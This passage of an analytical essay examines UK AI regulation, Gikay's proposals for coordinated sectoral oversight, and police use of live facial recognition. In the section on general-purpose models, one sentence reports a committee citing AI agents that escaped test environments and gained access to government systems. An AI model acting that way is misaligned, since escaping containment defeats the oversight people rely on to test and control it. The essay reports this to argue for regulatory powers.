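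Discrimination is a harder problem for existing law. A paper summarised on Oxford Law Blogs (2023) argues that removing a suspect variable from a credit model achieves little, because the model can use other variables to predict the same outcome. A lender that ignores ethnicity may still use shopping habits that correlate with it. The paper recommends quality control of both data and models, and uses the AI Act's rules as an illustration. A right to reasons wouldn't replace these checks, because an applicant who learns why one application failed can't see a pattern across thousands.

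### What Gikay wants added to the UK plan

Gikay supported the white paper soon after it appeared, provided the government strengthened it. In his EU Law Analysis post, he argues that companies such as Google, Facebook and Clearview AI have no incentive to follow unenforceable guidelines. He wanted a statute requiring regulators to put the principles into practice, while leaving them to decide how. He also wanted individuals to be able to seek redress or compel compliance. In *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*, he adds fines and compensation to these proposals.

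He also wanted a stronger central body. Regulators would have to consult it, and it would issue non-binding opinions, much as the European Data Protection Board does for national data protection authorities. That board can also make binding decisions when those authorities disagree, but Gikay thinks the British body may not need this power.

By 2024 Gikay's conditions were more detailed. He wrote that the authority should be able to demand detailed reports from regulators, take part when they draft guidance, and recommend changes in enforcement. He warned that the framework would be "critically inadequate" without a statutory basis for these powers. Ministers would set the common rules in secondary legislation, which they make under powers in an Act of Parliament and with only light parliamentary scrutiny.

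Secondary legislation is quick to change, but ministers can use it to weaken rules as easily as to strengthen them. They could use the power to define "meaningful human involvement" for either purpose. Gikay treats limited scrutiny mainly as an advantage and doesn't say what would stop a government from using it to remove protections.

### Would UK companies lose out?

Some critics fear that looser rules would put British companies at a disadvantage in markets where customers want AI that meets strict standards. Gikay replies that companies selling only in Britain would benefit from rules that fit their risks, while exporters to the EU would follow the AI Act anyway and could adjust their products for each market. He thinks Britain's potential advantage lies in developing AI and sees no reason for the country to lead in regulating it.

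The first part of this is plausible for small companies, which would avoid the cost of duties designed for another market. The argument is weaker for exporters, because two sets of rules cost more to follow than one. The estimates Gikay cites for the cost of complying with the AI Act give some idea of what a purely domestic company could save, but he offers no figure for an exporter's extra cost. In his *Conversation* article, he had said that Britain needed to align its framework with rules elsewhere, especially the EU's, to strengthen its position as a leader.

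Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), sees a commercial opportunity that Gikay overlooks. It argues that Britain could use its expertise in testing AI to become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe. The committee also expects companies and the public to adopt AI more slowly if they do not trust it.

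### Overlaps, gaps and general-purpose models

Gikay acknowledges that regulators may overlap. He gives the example of self-driving cars, on which transport, insurance and data protection authorities could all issue conflicting guidance. Compulsory consultation would reveal such conflicts early, but a central body that can only make recommendations could not resolve them if neither regulator gave way.

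Gaps are harder to address, because a regulator may have no power over a harmful use. Gikay's example is the public sector equality duty, which makes public authorities consider how their decisions affect different groups. Private companies have no such duty, and he points out that they could therefore ignore that part of the white paper's fairness principle. A central authority could report this gap, but closing it would require legislation.

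The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes what has happened without the coordination Gikay wanted. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee of MPs and peers called the law "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody coordinates their work, that some victims have no means of redress, and that powerful developers can pass liability to the companies that use their systems.

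The committee's findings support Gikay's warnings about the white paper, but it draws a different conclusion. It wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. This is partly compatible with his proposals, since he too accepts bans where nobody can reduce a serious risk, and the committee wants "principled and risk-based" rules for other uses. They disagree mainly about who should enforce the rules.

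General-purpose models pose a more basic problem for Gikay's approach, which classifies AI by its use. A model in a credit-scoring product would fall to the financial regulator, but some risks arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally, and at that stage the model belongs to no sector. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and gained access to government systems. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or halt its deployment. Better coordination between sector regulators would not create these powers, so Gikay's approach needs either a regulator for model developers or statutory powers for the institute.

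### Waiting for evidence of harm

Critics could also object that under incrementalism, people must suffer before the rules improve. Gikay has a partial answer, because existing law applies from the start and his risk test is based on likely harm. In his account, lawmakers judge how severe a risk is, classify it, and then find out how often the harm occurs in practice. They could therefore restrict a dangerous use before anyone is hurt and adjust the rules later.

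That sequence depends on regulators hearing about the harm. Someone wrongly refused credit may never learn that the score was wrong, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that a system is safe. Rights to be given reasons for a decision and duties to report incidents need to come early, because regulators need the information they produce.

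Delay is also more dangerous when nobody can undo the harm. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies. Gikay's method works best for products that a regulator can correct or withdraw after a few failures, such as a lender's scoring software.

### The bill of 2024 and the law in December 2026

Gikay's 2024 article describes the legal basis for coordinated sectoralism as if it were already taking shape. It refers repeatedly to the "UK AI Act", which he says requires the government to create an AI Authority. This was a private member's bill, introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023 by Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, rather than by the government. It lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it did not become law.

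The bill would not have met all of Gikay's conditions. It added principles such as non-discrimination and inclusion to the white paper's five and required businesses to appoint responsible AI officers, but Gikay still found it too sparse. It also allowed the minister to revise the principles, change the authority's powers or abolish the authority.

The present government has given AI higher political priority but has not decided what a law should do. In July 2026 it appointed Kanishka Narayan as AI minister with a right to attend Cabinet. That October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its call for legislation on 18 November.

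On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Britain therefore still has neither the statutory duty on regulators that the white paper anticipated nor the central authority that Gikay considered essential.

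## Police use of live facial recognition

Gikay applies the same step-by-step method to policing, where he can rely on more existing law because the Human Rights Act and the public sector equality duty directly bind the police but not most lenders.

### How a deployment works

Live facial recognition (LFR) compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of face images that police load into the system for a deployment. A camera, usually on a marked van or a pole, films everyone who enters its zone. Software finds each face and converts features such as the width of the nose and the distance between the eyes into numbers. It then scores the face's similarity to each image on the watchlist. If a score reaches a threshold that police set in advance, the system alerts an operator, and officers compare the two images before deciding whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces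 fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

If a passer-by matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes their biometric data at once. Police use retrospective facial recognition (RFR) after the event, searching a database for a face from a stored image, such as a CCTV still.

### The Bridges case

The first legal challenge to LFR in the UK concerned two deployments by South Wales Police. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only if the interference has a proper legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. In 2019 the Divisional Court found that the deployments met all three conditions.

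The Court of Appeal disagreed about the first condition in 2020. It accepted that statutes, codes of practice and a force's own published policies could together provide the legal basis, but found that the South Wales policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate, and held that the force had not done all it reasonably could to check the software for racial or gender bias. It still considered the deployments proportionate, so police could in principle continue under better rules.

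### Gikay's 2023 proposals

The judgment is central to *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), in which Gikay argues that existing privacy, data protection and equality law already works, because the court used all three to find fault with the police. He is more cautious about compensation. A claim for misuse of private information would probably fail if the police had not disclosed the information to anyone, but a victim could seek damages under the Human Rights Act or sue for negligence after a wrongful detention.

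However, court cases are a slow way to find bad policies. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) describes a case decided in April 2026 as only the second major challenge to police LFR in England and Wales.

Gikay identifies four gaps:

- Watchlists. After *Bridges*, the police adopted closed lists of who could be included, such as suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people at risk. The lists set no minimum for the seriousness of an offence. He wants national rules that reserve LFR for serious crime, with some flexibility.
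- Time, place and context. Police should have reason to expect people on the watchlist to be in the area, and should take particular care near schools, places of worship and political demonstrations.
- Publicity. Signs and advance notices help suspects to avoid the cameras. Police should either give less notice or search for suspects mainly by covert LFR, keeping open deployments for vulnerable people and public events.
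- Approval. A court should approve covert deployments, after the event if the case is urgent.

He would make these changes through secondary legislation, national guidance or local policy. His position on protests varies. Brunel University's *Do not ban but regulate police use of live facial recognition* summarises an article in which he suggests guidance barring LFR from political events, but in the 2023 paper he rejects a blanket ban.

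The covert proposal is the weakest of the four. Its main evidence is a drop in correct alerts at deployments by the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force. Eight deployments in 2022 produced 26 correct alerts, while eight between April and June 2023 scanned about 97,000 faces and produced five correct alerts and two arrests. Gikay admits that differences in crowds and watchlists could explain the drop, and the Met's later arrest totals do not suggest that publicity has made LFR useless. He also writes that covert surveillance of this kind already needs a judge's approval. But the provision he cites, section 32A of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, mainly concerns local authorities, and police forces authorise such surveillance internally. The judicial check that makes his proposal more acceptable would therefore need new law.

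### What the accuracy and arrest figures measure

Supporters and opponents of LFR often quote figures that measure different things. Gikay uses early police records to show that the technology finds wanted people. However, an independent review of six Met trial deployments by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found that only 19.05% of matches were correct.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
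| South Wales Police, 13 deployments, 2017 | 15 arrests | Arrests |
| Met, nine deployments, 2020–2022 | 9 "arrests/disposals" | Police outcomes, not all necessarily arrests |
| Fussey and Murray, all matches | 8 of 42 correct (19.05%) | How often an alert was right |
| Fussey and Murray, people stopped | 8 of 22 correct (36.36%) | How often a stop was right |

The last two rows differ because officers rejected 16 matches without approaching anyone. Gikay's breakdown leaves another four matches unexplained. He thinks the second percentage is the better guide to harm, since a false alert that an officer dismisses doesn't affect the passer-by. That is reasonable, but the same figures mean that police stopped 14 people by mistake. Gikay calls finding eight wanted people in 22 stops a good result, but he doesn't compare it with ordinary police stops.

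Most of a system's alerts can be wrong even if it misjudges very few faces. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises all ten and wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others, it produces about 20 false alerts. Two-thirds of its alerts are wrong, although it has misjudged only 0.02% of the crowd. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, used the share of false alerts when it called police LFR "over 85% inaccurate".

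The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested accuracy more directly in 2023. It ran two systems, including the one that the Met and South Wales Police both used, alongside five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The systems performed worst on Black women, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring because chance could explain the differences, but it does not show that the software is equally accurate for every group.

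Gikay also wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported an "alarming" wrongful arrest or abusive encounter caused by facial recognition in the UK. He contrasted this with the United States, where police in New Jersey had jailed Nijeer Parks, a Black man, for 11 days after a false RFR match. He suggested that lower policing standards and private prisons might partly explain the American cases, but offered no direct evidence.

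Recent arrest totals are much larger. In his January 2026 submission to the Home Office, Gikay cites over 900 Met arrests in one year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests among more than 470,000 people who passed the cameras, or about one in 2,700. These figures show that LFR now finds wanted people regularly, but not how many of them police would have found anyway or how many were later convicted.

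According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Met also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the pilot area compared with the previous year. The announcement gives no figure for similar areas without cameras, so the fall may have other causes. According to the same announcement, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. A correct match can therefore lead police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong that day.

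### Misidentifications and the Met's policy

The UK record has worsened since Gikay's 2023 article. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist, near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later paid to settle his original claim. Gikay relies heavily on human review as a safeguard, but in this case the officers' doubts did not end the encounter.

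Campaigners have also cited the case of a man police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. SC Media mentions the case but does not name him or say whether the match was live or retrospective.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, also challenged the Met's revised LFR policy of September 2024. They argued that it still left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the judgment, explains that the policy allows LFR in three situations:

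- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important sites
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present

Senior officers must authorise deployments and assess whether each one is proportionate, including its possible effect on protest.

The ruling supports Gikay's 2023 view that a force can correct the faults found in *Bridges* by rewriting its policy, without a new statute. But the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, so the court did not settle those questions. It also considered only the Met's policy, and other forces may have weaker ones.

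The evidence of bias has also changed. In October 2025 the National Physical Laboratory reported to the Home Office on RFR software made by Cognitec. Gikay says the test found that Black women were significantly more likely to be misidentified. This weakens his earlier suggestion that fears of discrimination in Britain rested largely on conjecture, though it does not contradict the 2023 result, which concerned different software for a different task. The Home Office says independent tests have shown a replacement RFR algorithm to be without bias, and it plans to offer the algorithm to forces from 2027. Its announcement gives no test figures.

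### The submission of January 2026

By January 2026 Gikay wanted Parliament to legislate on police use of biometric technology. His submission proposes an Act that sets out general principles, safeguards and oversight, and leaves the detailed rules for each use to regulations, codes of practice and local policies. The Act would also cover software that infers emotions or predicts crime, so that Parliament would not have to pass a law for every new tool. It would exclude private companies and the intelligence services, to which other laws apply.

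The most important part is a proportionality test with four rules:

1. Police may use facial recognition to find vulnerable people or identify the dead without showing that an offence is serious.
2. In all other cases the purpose must be to address serious harm. Relevant factors include the offence, its frequency, the urgency of the threat and the number and nature of the victims.
3. Offences that carry only a fine or a short prison term cannot by themselves justify LFR in public or an RFR search of a database that police do not run. Police may still search their own databases, and may include minor offenders in an LFR deployment aimed mainly at serious ones.
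4. An independent body may authorise an otherwise excluded use in exceptional circumstances.

Gikay supports the threshold with a Home Office survey of 3,920 people on whether police use of the technology was acceptable for different crimes. For LFR, 88–89% accepted its use against terrorism and murder, 57% against fraud and 56% against antisocial behaviour. RFR had slightly more support in each case. He suggests that the public may not regard LFR as proportionate for low-level crime, but a majority accepted it even there. The survey is better evidence for stricter limits on using LFR for minor offences than for ruling out its use.

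The submission divides searches of passport, immigration and other government databases into three tiers:

| Risk | Purpose of search | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| High | Investigating minor offences | Independent authorisation |
| Medium | Investigating serious offences such as murder, rape or large-scale fraud | Serious-harm threshold |
| Low | Finding missing or vulnerable people; identifying injured, unwell or dead people | No threshold |

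The top tier is "high-risk" because the benefit of solving a minor offence is too small to justify the danger to innocent people. A senior officer would have to approve every search, and at least two officers would have to verify any match. Police would have to make further checks before treating the matched person as a suspect.

Gikay would let superintendents continue to authorise ordinary deployments of live facial recognition. Gikay sees no evidence that this system fails, and would require outside approval only for the excluded offences.

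A single oversight body would set technical standards, require independent testing, inspect equipment and handle complaints. A complaint about one deployment may now involve data protection, equality law and police procedure, which different regulators oversee. The new body would handle the whole complaint, and the Information Commissioner's Office would keep only police data matters unrelated to these technologies.

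Gikay now favours an Act of Parliament with a dedicated regulator over guidance and secondary legislation, which is the largest change in his position since 2023. He had already accepted in the earlier article that incremental changes might not be enough to regulate the companies that develop the software, so the change is not a complete reversal. He does not repeat his proposal for more covert use, though the consultation did not cover covert operations. He still wants to reserve LFR mainly for serious crime, leave most overt deployments to senior police officers and avoid a ban.

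### A minor offence under the four rules

Gikay uses section 4A of the Public Order Act 1986 as an example. The section covers threatening, abusive or insulting words, behaviour or signs that intentionally cause harassment, alarm or distress. The maximum penalty is six months in prison, a fine or both. Police might want to find someone who displayed an insulting placard at a peaceful demonstration.

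The police cannot rely on the first rule because the person is neither vulnerable nor missing. One insulting sign is unlikely to amount to serious harm under the second. The third rule prevents police from setting up LFR just to find this person and from searching passport photographs, although they may compare a CCTV still with the Police National Database. They would need an exceptional reason and independent authorisation under the fourth rule to go further.

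European human rights law supports the same conclusion. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to privacy and free expression by using facial recognition to pursue a minor administrative offence.

However, the exception in the third rule would let police add the demonstrator to the watchlist for a deployment aimed mainly at violent offenders. A large force will nearly always be looking for some violent offenders, so the rule may do little to keep minor suspects off watchlists. Parliament could prevent this by applying the seriousness threshold to each person on the list.

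Penalties are also a rough measure of seriousness. Theft carries a maximum sentence of seven years in England and Wales, although most shoplifters receive far less. The law would have to specify whether the maximum or the likely sentence counts, and Gikay does not give a number of months or years.

### The case for a ban or a pause

Opponents argue that better rules for choosing suspects do not solve the main problem, which is that LFR scans everyone. Nearly all the people it checks are innocent, and some may stay away from a protest if they expect police to identify them. In the 2022 article *Facial recognition*, Gikay responds to a University of Cambridge report that called for a broad ban and criticised the lack of redress for people harmed by the technology.

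In the submission, Gikay says that Matthew Ryder's 2022 legal review proposed a blanket prohibition in public places, and that Fussey, Murray and Big Brother Watch want a moratorium. But his 2023 article cites Ryder as calling for a moratorium until Parliament passes a comprehensive law. The difference matters because such a moratorium ends once suitable rules exist. In June 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) quoted the director of Liberty, another civil liberties group, asking the Met to pause for the same reason.

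Gikay replies that a ban or pause would have prevented hundreds of arrests and the collection of evidence that lawmakers need, including two independent tests for bias. He compares the campaign against live facial recognition with earlier opposition to CCTV, which police now treat as indispensable. In *UK police's use of facial recognition tech*, he predicts that efforts to stop police from using the technology will probably fail because of its benefits, public support and existing safeguards.

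The argument from evidence is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. The National Physical Laboratory deployed LFR for its 2023 study, and Parliament could allow similar controlled trials while suspending routine use. The 2025 test concerned RFR, so a pause limited to live cameras would not necessarily have prevented it. But trials would not show how officers behave in everyday deployments, and wanted people would remain free during the pause. The choice depends partly on how many of the arrests police could have made by other means, which the published totals do not show.

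Some critics also fear that temporary cameras will become permanent. Gikay answered in 2023 that the police removed the cameras after each deployment and that human rights law would probably prevent them from building a permanent network. The Met now plans to put dozens of remotely monitored cameras on street furniture in central London by the end of 2026. SC Media describes the mountings as temporary, but Foot reports that the cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. This makes Gikay's reassurance less convincing than when the police used a few vans.

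### How the EU's rules compare

During the drafting of the EU AI Act, the Commission proposed allowing police to use LFR in limited cases, while the European Parliament wanted to prohibit it. The final Article 5 prohibits it with exceptions. Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, summarises the result as permission to use LFR for serious crimes such as terrorism, but the conditions are much stricter than his summary suggests.

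Police may use real-time identification in public only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

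A member state must first pass a national law allowing such use, which may set stricter limits. A court or independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for.

Gikay's proposal is more permissive than the EU's rules. It would let a superintendent approve a search for a murder suspect, whereas the EU requires approval from outside the police. The demonstrator with the placard could be on a British watchlist as a secondary target, but the EU's exceptions do not cover such an offence. The EU list also omits fraud, which Gikay would treat as serious if it were large-scale. His general objection to closed lists applies here, but a closed list is easier to defend when it limits the state's power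 to scan a crowd than when it determines which products need paperwork.

### The government's decision

The Home Office announced the outcome of its consultation on 4 November 2026. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework and a new independent oversight body that will take over and expand existing roles. The framework resembles Gikay's plan in structure, but it will also cover other public bodies, which he wanted to leave out.

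The law will require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence, so that officers deploy the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. In his 2023 article, Gikay had asked for a higher standard, a "reasonable likelihood". Police will also have to use independently tested technology and follow a statutory code. If a force breaks the rules, the regulator will be able to seek an injunction to stop it using the technology. The Home Office also plans a separate code for shops and other businesses.

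William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but has seen practice differ between forces. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which rules will be in the Act itself and whether the regulator will have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.
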